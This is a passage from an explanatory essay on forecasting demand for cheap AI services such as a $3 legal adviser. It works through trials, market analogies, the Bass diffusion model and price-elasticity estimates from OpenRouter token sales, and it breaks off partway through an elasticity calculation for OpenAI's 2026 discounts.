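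A trial in Phoenix used the real technology instead of a human driver. *An Evaluation of the Valley Metro–Waymo Automated Vehicle RideChoice Mobility on Demand* (Stopher, Magassy and colleagues, 2021) covers older and disabled people who could already get subsidised taxi rides and could now also take a Waymo for $3. Riders used Waymo much more than the other subsidised rides between midnight and 6 a.m., even though it had a safety operator aboard. In a survey with 35 respondents, 59% said they were making more trips since the service began. A short ride cost the same as before, so a lower price can explain little of any increase. But the participants were volunteers, and they reported the increase themselves.

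Relying on volunteers was also a problem in Sacramento, where 88% of participants had a university degree, compared with 29% in the region. Recruiting at random and recording who refuses would show how unusual the participants are. Larger samples would also help, but a driver cost about $2,500 per household per week, mostly to keep someone on call for a single family.

Some effects will not appear in any trial that researchers can afford. If every household in Sacramento had a self-driving car, the roads would be more crowded and some people would presumably travel less. A trial with a few dozen cars cannot slow traffic enough to test this.

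### Prototypes and hidden operators

A human cannot imitate every new product. To forecast sales of an electric car in the 1990s, Urban, Weinberg and Hauser simulated the future market instead (*Premarket Forecasting of Really-New Products*, 1996). Respondents used a computer to explore a world in which electric cars were already on sale, with news articles, advertisements, a showroom and other buyers' opinions, and then said how likely they were to buy one. This method, called information acceleration, tries to give people the knowledge they would have by the time of the launch, which neither an ordinary survey nor a one-week trial can do.

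The answers are still stated preferences, so they need the same corrections as other survey answers. They also depend on how the researchers describe the future. A forecaster can test how much this matters by showing some respondents articles about satisfied owners and others articles about flat batteries.

Interface designers use a different technique, called a Wizard of Oz study, in which participants type or speak to what they think is a computer while a person in another room produces the replies. In a well-known example from 1983, Gould, Conti and Hovanecz asked people to compose letters by talking to a "listening typewriter", which was really a hidden typist. The researchers could restrict the vocabulary the machine seemed to understand, and they found that some imperfect versions worked about as well as writing by hand.

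Hiding the operator removes much of the awkwardness the Sacramento participants described. It also lets researchers match the quality they expect from the machine, by making the operator slower or less knowledgeable. But most of these studies take place in a laboratory, where people use the system because the researcher asked them to. To forecast demand, the researcher has to let people take the service home and see whether they keep using it. Deception is also harder to justify outside the laboratory, since people may tell a machine things they would not want a stranger to read. One compromise is to tell participants that staff may read their messages, without saying who or what writes the replies.

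### A trial of cheap legal advice

Suppose a forecaster gives 200 adults in the legal-advice example free calls to a human adviser for eight weeks, and they make 60 calls. That is 0.3 calls per person in eight weeks, or 1.95 a year, which comes to 195 million consultations a year for 100 million adults. If half of the calls were about problems that people had put off since before the trial, the continuing rate is half as high, and the forecast falls to about 98 million.

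The timing of the calls can help the forecaster choose between these figures. If people had a backlog of 30 calls and cleared it in the first four weeks, they would make about 45 calls in that time and 15 in the last four weeks. With no backlog, they would make about 30 in each half of the trial. The last four weeks give an estimate less affected by any backlog, but 15 calls are very few to base a national forecast on.

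Even an estimate based on all 60 calls is imprecise. If the calls came from 30 people who called twice each, another sample of 200 might well contain anywhere from 20 to 40 callers, which implies 130 to 260 million consultations before any adjustment for backlog. A bigger trial would narrow this range, and it is more affordable here than in Sacramento because one adviser can serve many people. Even at the full $300 per consultation, a trial with 2,000 adults and 600 calls would cost about $180,000 and shrink the range to roughly 175 to 215 million.

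Everyone in the trial has heard of the adviser and knows how to call, and adding participants would not correct for this. If only 40% of adults know about the real service in its fifth year, and they use it as often as the participants did, the two forecasts become 78 million and 39 million. The first is close to the lower of the two survey-based forecasts, 66 million, but only because of the assumed 40% awareness, which the trial cannot test.

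The trial also provides little evidence about substitution. The country's adults buy 0.1 legal consultations each per year, so 200 of them would normally buy about three in eight weeks. Even if they bought none during the trial, the forecaster could not tell whether the adviser had replaced those consultations or the drop was due to chance. Substitution is capped at 10 million consultations, so at least 88 million of the 98 million total would be induced.

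Not charging probably matters little here, because the half hour is a bigger burden on the user than the $3 fee would be. But some people who would make a free call will not enter their card details to pay $3. The forecaster could give each participant some money at the start, let them keep whatever they don't spend, and charge $3 a call. The effect of using a human adviser is harder to correct for, since some people will trust a lawyer more than a machine and others will be too embarrassed to tell a lawyer about their debts. The forecaster could randomly assign half of the participants to a text service that appears automated, with lawyers writing the replies, and compare how often each group uses its service.

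## Reasoning from comparable markets

A forecaster can also look at existing markets for comparable services. If several countries run free legal advice lines, for instance, the number of calls is evidence of how much people would use a $3 AI adviser. Marketing researchers call such a market an analogy. Its customers made real choices, so there is no hypothetical bias, and the records often cover many years, whereas a trial with a human stand-in covers weeks at most.

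It is hard to decide which markets are comparable, because an optimist can compare almost any new product with the mobile phone and a pessimist can compare it with one that failed. Mas-Machuca, Sainz and Martinez-Costa (2014), in *A review of forecasting models for new products*, recommend analogies when a new product extends an existing one or is easy to compare with others. An AI legal adviser only partly fits that description, because it does a familiar job but at a hundredth of the usual fee.

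### Choosing the markets

The forecaster should list the candidate markets before looking at what happened in them. People tend to pick analogies that are recent, easy to recall or only superficially similar, and their first choice keeps influencing them after they have seen better ones, according to research cited in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013). Successes are also easier to remember than failures, so it helps to select markets by a rule such as "every national advice line opened since 1990", which will include the lines that hardly anyone called.

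The next step is to compare the candidates with the new service on price, effort and who pays. For the legal-advice example, a first list might look like this:

| Candidate market | Fee to the user | Effort | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone legal advice line | None | A call, often with a wait | Government or charity |
| General AI chatbot | None, or a subscription | A few minutes | User or AI company |
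| Tax-return software | Often tens of dollars | An hour or more, once a year | User |
| Advice from a pharmacist | None | A trip to the shop | Pharmacy, out of its sales |

None of these matches the $3 service exactly. Tax software is a poor match because the law requires people to file a return, whereas nobody has to ask about a dispute with a landlord. Advice lines match better on price and subject, but callers speak to a person.

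The forecaster then keeps every market that matches reasonably well, not just the closest, and reports the spread of outcomes. Most of these markets will have had decades to grow, while the forecast may be for a service's fifth year, so the last step is to fit a growth curve.

### The Bass model

The most widely used curve comes from a 1969 paper by Frank Bass. In his model, some people take up a new product on their own initiative, and others do so because people around them have. The yearly version is

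new users this year = (p + q × N / m) × (m − N)

Here m is the number of people who will eventually use the product and N is the number who had started by the end of last year, so m − N people have yet to start. The first bracket is the chance that each of them starts this year. The coefficient of innovation, p, is that chance when nobody else uses the product. The coefficient of imitation, q, controls how much the chance rises as other people start.

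A review of published estimates found averages of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, as Albers (2004), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch*, reports. Suppose 40 million adults in the legal-advice example will eventually use the service, and it spreads at this average speed:

| Year | Users at start (millions) | Chance that a non-user starts | New users (millions) | Users at end (millions) |
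|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.0% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.1% | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 5.7% | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 7.7% | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 10.2% | 3.3 | 10.9 |

After five years the service has 27% of its eventual users. Growth is fastest in the eighth year, when 4.4 million people start, and then slows because fewer potential users are left. The five-year total depends heavily on q. It would be 8 million users with a q of 0.2 and 15 million with a q of 0.6.

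The number of eventual users, m, matters even more, because doubling it doubles every figure in the last column. Past sales of another product don't help estimate m, since two products can spread at the same speed and reach very different numbers of people. Forecasters usually take m from surveys, population data or managers' judgement. *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014) explains why managers tend to set it too high. They may exaggerate on purpose when competing for money, or may have worked on the product for so long that they notice only the good news.

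The forecaster estimates p and q by fitting the formula to the sales of comparable products. Albers warns against averaging each coefficient separately across products, because the estimates depend on one another. When extra years of data raise the number of adopters observed by 10%, the fitted p typically rises by 15%, q falls by 10% and m rises by 5%. An average p may therefore be a poor match for an average q. The forecaster can instead calculate a separate curve for each comparable product and look at the range of forecasts.

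The formula does not allow for a slow start. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva cite research in which "really new" household products took an average of ten years to take off. Bass suggested waiting until adoption reached 1% to 3% of its peak before using the model, but forecasters working before launch cannot do that. The formula also describes only first use, so the analyst has to estimate separately how often people return. And the model suits innovations that have no close competitors, according to *The Bass Model*, a technical note, whereas a legal service would compete with lawyers and general chatbots.

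### Satellite television

In 1992, two years before the satellite broadcaster DirecTV began selling its service, Bass, Gordon and colleagues used the Bass model to forecast subscriptions for its first five years (*DIRECTV*, 2001). Part of their information came from a survey of purchase intentions and the rest from what they call "guessing by analogy". They asked managers whether subscriptions would grow more like sales of colour televisions in the 1960s or cable subscriptions in the 1980s, and the managers chose cable.

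The researchers judged the forecast "quite good" against actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999. American households with this kind of satellite television rose from 7.2 million in June 1998 to 10.1 million in June 1999, according to the US telecoms regulator's *Video programming competition assessment*. Schaeffler's *U.S. DBS Subscriber Growth* (2000) reports about 12 million by January 2000.

Forecasters without access to the 1992 study also came fairly close, which gives an idea of how hard the task was. Time's *Cable Gets Dished* reported that media analysts around the launch expected 8 million to 10 million satellite customers by 2000, between a sixth and a third too few. DirecTV told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that it still expected to reach 10 million on its own by the turn of the century. That was about a fifth too high, since Schaeffler gives it 70% of the market, or about 8.4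 million.

The 1992 forecast is weak evidence for the method in general. It covers one product, and Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran point out that the test used only five observations. The forecasters also evaluated their own forecast, and they might have been less likely to write up a failure. Satellite television also had an unusually good analogy, because cable customers were already paying a monthly fee for extra channels.

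### A test on 21 products

Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran ran a much larger test on American sales of consumer electronics. They fitted the Bass model to the sales of 23 older products, such as fax machines and video recorders, up to 1995. They used the resulting values of p and q to forecast the annual sales of 21 later products, including DVD players, digital cameras and smartphones. They measured the average forecast error as a percentage of each product's average annual sales.

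| Where p and q came from | Average error |
|---|---|
| One older product, picked at random | 69% |
| The most similar older product | 65% |
| The three most similar | 59% |
| The five most similar | 53% |
| All 23 older products | 53% |
| A regression on product features | 54% |
| Published averages for consumer electronics | 69% or 103%, depending on the source |

Errors were high with every method. Averaging several products worked better than relying on one, and most of the gain came from the first five or six. The researchers scored every product on features such as portability, price and whether a substitute was expected soon, but a product chosen for its similarity was not clearly better than a random one, since the gap between 65% and 69% could easily be chance.

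Two further calculations show where the error came from. The model still missed by 14% when it was fitted to a product's own sales after the fact, because sales do not follow a smooth curve. The error was 30% when the best analogy for each product was picked with hindsight, so even a forecaster who always chose the best analogy would have missed by that much.

A real forecast would probably do worse than the table suggests. Goodwin and colleagues gave every method the eventual size of the market, m, which they took from the later products' actual sales. They also dropped older products whose sales did not give a sensible curve. On the other hand, all their products were consumer electronics, which limited how different the candidates could be, so the test does not show that a forecaster can ignore price or effort when comparing a free phone line with a $300 lawyer.

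The age of the analogies was also a problem. Later products had higher values of q, perhaps because news travels faster online or prices fall faster, and the regression underestimated q by 0.26 on average. A forecaster who uses the spread of video recorders to predict that of an AI service may also underestimate q.

### The market that the new service replaces

Forecasters often assume that the market for a new service will be as large as the market it replaces. In June 2014 investors valued the ride-hailing company Uber at $17 billion. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, thought this was far too high. In his blog post *A Disruptive Cab Ride to Riches* (Damodaran, 2014), he estimated the world's taxi and limousine market at $100 billion a year and expected it to grow to $183 billion by 2024. He assumed Uber would win 10% of that market and keep 20% of each fare,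 and valued the company at $5.9 billion.

Bill Gurley, an early investor who sat on Uber's board, replied in Above the Crowd's *How to Miss by a Mile* (2014) that the estimate might be too low by a factor of 25. He argued that cheaper cars that arrived in five minutes would attract people who never took taxis, such as couples going out to dinner in the suburbs. Some people might even give up owning a car, and he thought the world spent $6 trillion a year on car ownership. Business Insider's *An Early Uber Investor Says The Company Could Be Worth A Lot* (2014) puts his estimate of the market at $450 billion to $1.3 trillion.

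Gurley had a financial interest in a high estimate, but he also had data from San Francisco. Uber's founders had found a report estimating that people there spent about $120 million a year on taxis and limousines. By June 2014, according to Uber's chief executive, Uber was taking in a "healthy multiple" of that. Gurley thought the market was potentially three times its old size and still growing.

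That number mattered because Damodaran had already calculated that a market of about $300 billion would justify the $17 billion price, with his other assumptions unchanged. He had also allowed for some growth from services like Uber, so Gurley was wrong to write that he had assumed none. They disagreed about how much new use there would be, and the best evidence on that came from the city where Uber had operated longest.

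In a later post, Damodaran (2014) called Gurley's account coherent but said he would wait before accepting it. He proposed asking whether each claim about a market is possible, plausible or probable. By that standard, a tripled taxi market was at least plausible in 2014, but the evidence that people were giving up their cars was only anecdotal.

Ten years later the stock market valued Uber at well over $150 billion, as the technology writer Siegler noted in a look back at the dispute. Discounted at 12% a year, the rate Damodaran used for Uber's early years, $150 billion in 2024 is worth about $48 billion in 2014. This is roughly eight times Damodaran's estimate and nearly three times the valuation at which investors had bought in. The comparison somewhat overstates Uber's 2014 value, because later investors put billions more into the company.

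The number of trips is a more direct check on the size of the market. *The Case for $285 Uber*, a blog post by the investor Compounding Alpha, puts Uber's volume at over 12 billion trips a year. Damodaran's forecast for 2024 implied about $18 billion in fares, which would be $1.50 a trip. Gurley's factor of 25 implied about $250 billion, or $21 a trip. The real average is almost certainly between the two, although Uber's trips include food deliveries, which neither man counted.

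Stratechery's *Why Uber is Worth $18.2 Billion* compared treating the taxi industry as Uber's ceiling to treating typewriters as the ceiling for personal computers. The same mistake may explain a famous forecast about mobile phones. In 1980, the story goes, AT&T hired the consulting firm McKinsey to predict how many Americans would have a mobile phone by 2000. The firm predicted 900,000, and the actual figure was 109 million. Gurley quotes the story from an article he had seen on Twitter, and the passage doesn't cite McKinsey's report or explain how the firm got its number. The forecast may well be genuine, but it is too poorly documented to be a test of any method.

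Albers tells a similar story about T-Mobile, which at first thought only business people would need mobile phones, because they were short of time and often travelled. Millions of teenagers with plenty of time then bought them. T-Mobile had correctly identified the people with the most obvious need, but a list of existing users would not have included the teenagers.

### The wage bill of an occupation

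A common argument estimates the market for AI in an occupation from what people now pay for that occupation's work. If a country spends $20 billion a year on lawyers, the argument goes, the market for an AI lawyer is $20 billion.

Using lawyers' total revenue to estimate demand for a legal-advice service treats all of their work as one product. Suppose the lawyers in the legal-advice example bring in $20 billion a year. Their 10 million consultations at $300 each account for $3 billion, and the rest comes from work such as drafting contracts and appearing in court. A service that only gives advice can replace at most $3 billion of that revenue.

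Even the $3 billion figure is based on the old price of $300 per consultation. If all 10 million consultations moved to the AI service at $3 each, its revenue would be $30 million. It would need a billion consultations a year to bring in $3 billion. That is ten per adult, and about seven times the estimated 140 million legal problems the country's adults have. Spending would stay at $3 billion only if the price elasticity were one over the whole range from $300 to $3.

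Supporters of the argument could reply that the price won't fall that far. If only one company can build a good AI lawyer, it might charge $150 for a consultation, and a large part of the old spending would become its revenue. The wage bill is a more reasonable guide when suppliers can keep prices close to wages than when several companies offer similar services and compete on price, because competition turns most of the old spending into savings for customers.

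Spending can also rise. Uber charged less than taxis in some cities and served places that taxis rarely did, and total spending grew. The wage bill leaves out work that nobody is paid to do today, including handling most legal problems. It puts an upper limit on what customers could save on the work they already buy, but gives almost no information about how much they would use at a much lower price.

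The wage bill is an even worse basis for forecasting computing capacity, because a supplier needs the number of consultations, not their dollar value. Dividing the full $20 billion by $3 gives 6.7 billion consultations, or 67 per adult.

### What rich people already buy

Rich people can already have drivers, private tutors and a lawyer they can call at any time, so their habits might show what everyone would do if these services became cheap. When the Sacramento experiment gave ordinary households hired drivers, their cars covered 60% more miles.

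This method gives a much lower estimate for legal advice than the surveys and trials did. Suppose the richest tenth of adults in the example buy 0.3 consultations a year each, three times the national average. If every adult bought that many, the total would be 30 million a year. Some of that advice would concern inheritances, second homes and family companies, which most people do not have. If such advice makes up half the total, the estimate falls to 15 million.

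Rich people still face the $300 price, which can put off even a well-off tenant with a small dispute. Their purchases show how much people use the service when they have enough money for it, but not how they would use it if each use cost almost nothing.

The method works better for services paid for by the month or year, because one more use then costs nothing. A family with a full-time driver, for example, pays no more for an extra trip. Rich people still differ from everyone else in other ways. They may have staff to arrange things, so effort limits their use less, and some buy a service partly for status, which would fade if everyone had it.

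### How fast people have taken up AI

Generative AI, such as chatbots that write text or make images, has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) began a series of national surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64. By August 2025, nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT, about 55% of people in that age group had used generative AI. The figure was about 20% for the personal computer three years after IBM launched its first model, and about 30% for the internet three years after it opened fully to commercial traffic.

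The technologies in this comparison do not match on price or effort. A personal computer in the early 1980s cost well over a thousand dollars, and the internet required a computer and a phone line. ChatGPT was free and ran on devices that most people already owned. People also had to learn to use a computer, while a chatbot accepts ordinary sentences. AI would probably have spread faster than the computer even if people had found the two equally useful.

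The comparison still gives some guide to how fast a service will spread. A new AI service that is cheap and works on a phone is more likely to spread like ChatGPT than like the video recorder, so a forecaster has good reason to choose a high q, or to expect most eventual users to adopt the service within a few years. This reasoning does not apply to services that need new equipment or a regulator's approval.

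Early adoption cannot show where growth will stop. Albers describes research showing that when analysts fit the Bass model to a young product, the estimate of m, the eventual number of adopters, is usually close to the latest number of users. The estimate becomes stable only after new adoption has peaked. An analyst who fits the curve to AI adoption too early may therefore forecast that growth is about to end even if it is not.

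The share of people who have used AI also does not show how much they use it, and the figures combine all purposes. Clio's survey asked specifically about legal questions, so it is a closer match for the legal-advice example, but it too does not measure how often people asked.

### Applying this to legal advice

Suppose the forecaster finds six countries with free legal advice lines, which receive 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.0 calls per adult a year. In a country of 100 million adults, these rates would mean 60 million to 200 million consultations a year, with an average of about 117 million. At most 10 million could replace visits to lawyers, so at least 50 million would be induced at the lowest rate and at least 190 million at the highest.

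A forecast based on one line instead of six could have been almost any figure in that range. The most similar country might be the one with 0.6 calls or the one with 2.0, and the results for consumer electronics give little reason to trust a single match. The forecaster should still check why the lines differ. If the busiest line also answers questions about tax and pensions, some of its calls have nothing to do with legal problems, and the forecaster should lower the top of the range.

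The lines are also well established, while the forecast is for the AI service's fifth year. If the service spread at the average speed in the Bass model, it would have 27% of its eventual users by the end of that year, and the range would fall to between 16 million and 55 million. But many adults would already be used to asking a chatbot about legal problems, so the service could spread faster. The 60 million to 200 million range is reasonable if the forecaster expects the service to spread about as fast as chatbots have, and the forecaster should state that assumption next to the figures.

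The $3 fee and doubts about a machine's advice would reduce use compared with a free line staffed by people, but shorter waits would increase it. A line with too few advisers can't answer every call, so its count of answered calls understates demand. If the quietest line answers 0.6 calls per adult and leaves another 0.6 unanswered, demand could be as high as 1.2. Some of the unanswered calls will come from people who rang repeatedly about the same eviction, so the forecaster should ask the line how many different people called.

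## Extrapolating from price changes

Lawyers already sell legal advice at fees that go up and down, so a forecaster can measure how many more consultations people buy when the fee falls and extend that response to a fee of $3. Unlike data on advice lines or consumer electronics, these records cover actual purchases in the market being forecast, though at fees far above $3.

### Estimating an elasticity

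Suppose the lawyers in one region cut their fee from $300 to $270, and their consultations rise from 1,000 a month to 1,110. The fee fell by 10% and use rose by 11%, which makes the elasticity 1.1. If the lawyers then reverse the cut, the fee rises by 11% and use falls by 10%, which makes it 0.9. Economists avoid this inconsistency by using logarithms:

elasticity = ln(new use / old use) / ln(old price / new price)

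This gives 0.99 in both directions. The choice of formula matters much more for large changes. If a 90% price cut raises use tenfold, the logarithms give an elasticity of 1, while dividing the 900% rise by the 90% cut gives 10.

With records from many towns or months, analysts plot the logarithm of use against the logarithm of price and fit a line, whose slope gives the elasticity. This works only if prices differed for reasons unrelated to demand. Good lawyers tend to charge more and attract more clients, so an analyst who compared a popular $400 lawyer with an unpopular $200 one might wrongly conclude that higher fees attract clients.

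The same thing happens with language models. Companies charge for them by the token, which is roughly a word or part of a word, and many software developers buy tokens through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from most AI companies. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) compared each model's use on OpenRouter with the price customers paid. Models priced 10% lower had, on average, only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. They took this as a sign that demand is not very sensitive to price.

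But the plot compares very different products. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1.94 per million tokens and IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro cost less than 4 cents, yet customers used the Claude model several thousand times as much, presumably because it was better. When better models cost more, the effect of quality hides much of the effect of price.

Following one market over time has a similar problem. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, report that weekly use on OpenRouter grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Meanwhile, the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year. With those figures, the formula gives about 2.9. But the average price customers paid per token fell by only 17% a year, because they were buying better models, and with that price the formula gives about 19. Neither number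 is an elasticity, because models became more capable and more developers joined OpenRouter, so use would have grown even if prices had stayed the same.

### From $300 to $3

Even a perfect estimate of the elasticity at $300 describes only a short stretch of the demand curve. To get to $3, the forecaster has to assume a shape for the rest. Suppose the elasticity in the legal-advice example is 1 at the current fee of $300, where people buy 10 million consultations a year. Three common curves all fit that fact (P is the fee, and the results are in millions):

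- A straight line adds the same number of consultations for every dollar off the fee: 10 + (300 − P) / 30.
- An exponential curve adds the same percentage for every dollar: 10 × exp((300 − P) / 300).
- A constant-elasticity curve adds the same percentage for every percentage cut: 10 × (300 / P).

| Fee | Straight line | Exponential | Constant elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
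| $270 | 11 million | 11 million | 11 million |
| $150 | 15 million | 16 million | 20 million |
| $30 | 19 million | 25 million | 100 million |
| $3 | 20 million | 27 million | 1,000 million |

Records of a 10% fee cut could not tell these curves apart, and at $3 the highest forecast is 50 times the lowest.

The curves differ in whether demand responds to the dollars saved or the percentage saved. On the straight line and the exponential curve, a fall from $30 to $3 hardly matters, because it saves only $27. On the constant-elasticity curve, it raises demand by the same proportion as a fall from $300 to $30. The dollar saving seems the more realistic measure for a tenant with one dispute, who would probably pay $30 as readily as $3. The percentage seems more realistic for a company whose software asks a million legal questions a year, since the same fall would cut its bill from $30 million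 to $3 million.

A forecaster can rule out a billion consultations by setting a ceiling, such as the 140 million legal problems that the country's adults have each year. The logit formula can include such a ceiling because its curve flattens as use approaches it. But at a fee of $3, the formula predicts 26 million consultations if it uses the fee in dollars and 128 million, about five times as many, if it uses the logarithm of the fee.

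The choice of curve also determines how much an error in the elasticity matters. If the true elasticity at $300 could be from 0.5 to 1.5, the straight line gives 15 million to 25 million consultations at $3, while the constant-elasticity curve gives 100 million to 10 billion.

### A test on Kenyan electricity prices

The Kenyan experiment on electricity connections makes it possible to test these curves. Lee and colleagues found that 1.3% of households connected at the full price of $398 and 7.1% at $284. An analyst who knew only those two results could have fitted each curve to them and forecast take-up at $171 and for a free connection:

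| Curve | Forecast at $171 | Forecast when free |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 13% | 22% |
| Logit, using the price in dollars | 30% | 86% |
| Exponential | 38% | 488%, which is impossible |
| Constant elasticity | 91% | No finite answer |
| Actual take-up | 23.7% | About 95% |

The constant-elasticity forecast at $171 is almost four times too high, and the straight-line forecast is only about half the true figure. The elasticity was about 5.0 between $398 and $284 but about 2.4 between $284 and $171, so a curve that held it at 5.0 overshot. The straight line fell short because the first price cut, of $114, brought in 5.8% of households, while the next, of about the same size, brought in 16.6%. Lee and colleagues also tested and rejected the hypothesis that take-up rose in proportion to the subsidy.

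The logit curve did best at both prices, but partly by luck. The 1.3% was about 15 households out of 1,150, and the 7.1% was about 27 out of 380. With so few households, the true figure at $284 could easily have been 4.5% or 9.7%. The logit forecast at $171 would then have been 14% or 46%, and the constant-elasticity forecast 29% or an impossible 199%. The straight-line forecast would have stayed between 8% and 18%, so it is the least sensitive to chance, but both figures are too low.

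The two starting figures also cover different periods, since the 7.1% covers eight weeks and the 1.3% includes everyone who connected at full price during the study. If fewer than 1.3% would have connected at full price within eight weeks, the constant-elasticity curve would overshoot by even more.

Demand under a temporary offer can also differ from demand at a permanent price. The offer may understate demand because some families could not raise the cash before the deadline. But Lee and colleagues point out that it could overstate demand if families who would have connected later at the full price hurried to use the discount.

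### A price of zero

The constant-elasticity formula divides by the price, so it can't predict demand for a free service. The other curves can, but they may not capture how people respond to free offers. When fitted to the Kenyan results at $284 and $171, a straight line predicts that 49% of households will accept a free connection, and a logit curve predicts 72%. The actual share was about 95%.

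Lee and colleagues tested no price between $171 and zero, so their data cannot show whether take-up rose steadily as the price fell or jumped when it reached zero. Households that had to pay, unlike those offered a free connection, also had to travel to town and deposit the money at a bank, which cost a few dollars in time and transport. That is little compared with $171, but about as much as the fee in the legal-advice example. Having to enter card details would also put some people off, so demand for a free chatbot or advice line may be a poor guide to demand for a service that costs $3.

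Using the full cost, including the user's time, partly solves the problem. In the legal-advice example, the full cost falls only by a factor of about 24, so a constant elasticity of 1 gives about 240 million consultations at $3 instead of 1,000 million. The estimate for a free service is also now finite, at 310 million.

The forecast then depends on how much people value their time. If they valued an hour at $5 instead of $20, a $3 fee would lower the full cost from $302.50 to $5.50, and the forecast would be 550 million.

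### Estimates for language models

The best estimates of elasticity for AI come from token sales, and researchers have tried several ways to separate the effect of price from that of quality. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared sellers of the same open model. Any company with enough computers can run and sell an open model, and prices often differ widely between sellers. The study used 32,539 observations of daily token sales by seller and model.

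Comparing all the models sold on a given day gave an elasticity of 0.55. Comparing only sellers of the same model gave 1.08, so differences in quality had hidden about half of the effect. The preferred estimate, which also allows for lasting differences between sellers and daily swings in each model's popularity, is 1.11, with a margin of error from roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

Some of this response may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers. Customers can let the software choose a seller, partly based on price, so a cheaper seller may gain business without any customer noticing the price.

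Demirer and colleagues argue that demand in the whole market is less elastic than this, for the same reason that one lender's elasticity can exceed that of borrowing as a whole. Suppose ten companies each sell 10 million tokens of a model a day, and one of them cuts its price by 10%. If it sells 11% more, it gains 1.1 million tokens, but 1 million of those might come from the other nine, so total use grows by only 0.1 million. If all ten made the same cut, total use would rise by about 1 million tokens, or 1%, and the market's elasticity would be about 0.1.

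The direction of this argument is sound, but Demirer and colleagues did not measure the size of the difference. They also expect demand to respond more over longer periods, because firms take time to decide how to use language models.

Estimating demand for the whole market requires an assumption about use that did not happen. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a thesis at New York University's Stern School of Business, shows how much that assumption matters. Individual models hardly ever changed price in the 27 weeks of data, so Lisk grouped them into 20 products, such as one company's flagship models. The average price of a product does change, but partly because customers switch to cheaper models within it.

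Lisk's method needs a figure for the potential market, including use that customers bought elsewhere or did not buy at all. This figure cannot be calculated from OpenRouter's records. The average elasticity was 0.78 when Lisk assumed that the potential market was twice the observed use, and 1.10 when Lisk assumed that it was one and a half times the observed use. The first estimate implies that lower prices would reduce total spending, and the second implies that they would raise it.

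Zhang and colleagues compared models, adjusting for their scores on capability tests, and found an elasticity of about 0.7. They had hoped to use the release of very cheap models by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 as a natural experiment. But other companies barely changed their prices in response, and the same calculation gave similar answers for other eight-week periods in which DeepSeek released no such models. They concluded that their estimate reflects lasting differences between expensive and cheap models. The estimate is too low if expensive models have advantages that the tests miss.

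Zhang and colleagues also looked at what happened when companies changed a model's list price. Only about a third of the effect appeared in the first three weeks, because developers take time to switch. Allowing for that delay, the researchers estimated an elasticity of 0.87, with a range of 0.36 to 1.49.

Profit margins suggest a higher elasticity. A company facing an elasticity below one could earn more by raising its price, even though it would sell less. If companies set prices to maximise profit, the typical margin of 73% implies an elasticity between 1.4 and 1.9. A company that keeps its prices low to win customers would face a lower elasticity than its margin implies.

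| Source | What it compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models, ignoring quality | About 0.06 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Different models on the same day | 0.55 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Sellers of the same model | 1.08 to 1.11 |
| Lisk | Groups of models, with two assumed market sizes | 0.78 or 1.10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models, adjusting for capability | About 0.7 |
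| Zhang and colleagues | The same model before and after a price change | 0.87 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prices and costs, assuming maximum profit | 1.4 to 1.9 |

All of these estimates measure how much business a seller, a model or a group of models gains by being cheaper, so they include customers who switch from a competitor. They also describe only how people choose between models, not how many tokens they use for each job. Developers might use more if tokens became cheaper, for example by having a model check its work several times. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a separate response and leave it out of their 0.7. All the data come from OpenRouter, whose customers can switch models easily, unlike many large companies with long contracts.

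### When greater efficiency raises total use

People often expect cheaper AI to increase the total amount of computing used for AI. This would be a case of the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, in which total use of a resource rises as it is used more efficiently.

Suppose better software halves the computing needed for each token, and the price of a token also halves. Total computing stays the same if customers buy twice as many tokens, which means an elasticity of one. Total computing rises if the elasticity is higher, an outcome called a Jevons paradox. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity only just above one for individual sellers, and the market's elasticity should be lower, so they think a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run, though possible over longer periods.

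The elasticity threshold of one applies only if prices fall in proportion to computing per token. If computing per token halves but the seller lowers the price by only 29%, customers have to buy twice as many tokens to keep total computing constant, which requires an elasticity of 2.

Prices can also fall faster than computing per token. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of one of its models by 80% and attributed the cut to greater efficiency. But OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) quantifies only two of the gains, a 20% lower cost of serving a model and over 15% more efficient token generation. Together these would reduce computing per token by about 30%. If that were the full saving, total computing would rise once use grew by more than 43%. After an 80% price cut, an elasticity of only 0.22 would produce that much growth. OpenAI may have made larger,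 unpublished savings, so the threshold could be higher.

### OpenRouter's discounts in 2026

The model with the 80% cut was GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI had released on 9 July 2026 along with the larger Terra and the most capable of the three, Sol. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter customers paid half the list price for Luna and Terra. On 30 July OpenAI also cut Luna's list price by 80% and Terra's by 20%. From then until the OpenRouter discount ended, Luna cost those customers 90% less than at launch, and Terra 60% less.

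OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* (2026) compares average daily use during the discounts with the average for 8 to 26 July. Use of Terra rose 5.6 times and use of Luna 13.8 times. The formula gives these elasticities:

- Terra: ln(5.6) / ln(1 / 0.4) ≈ 1.9
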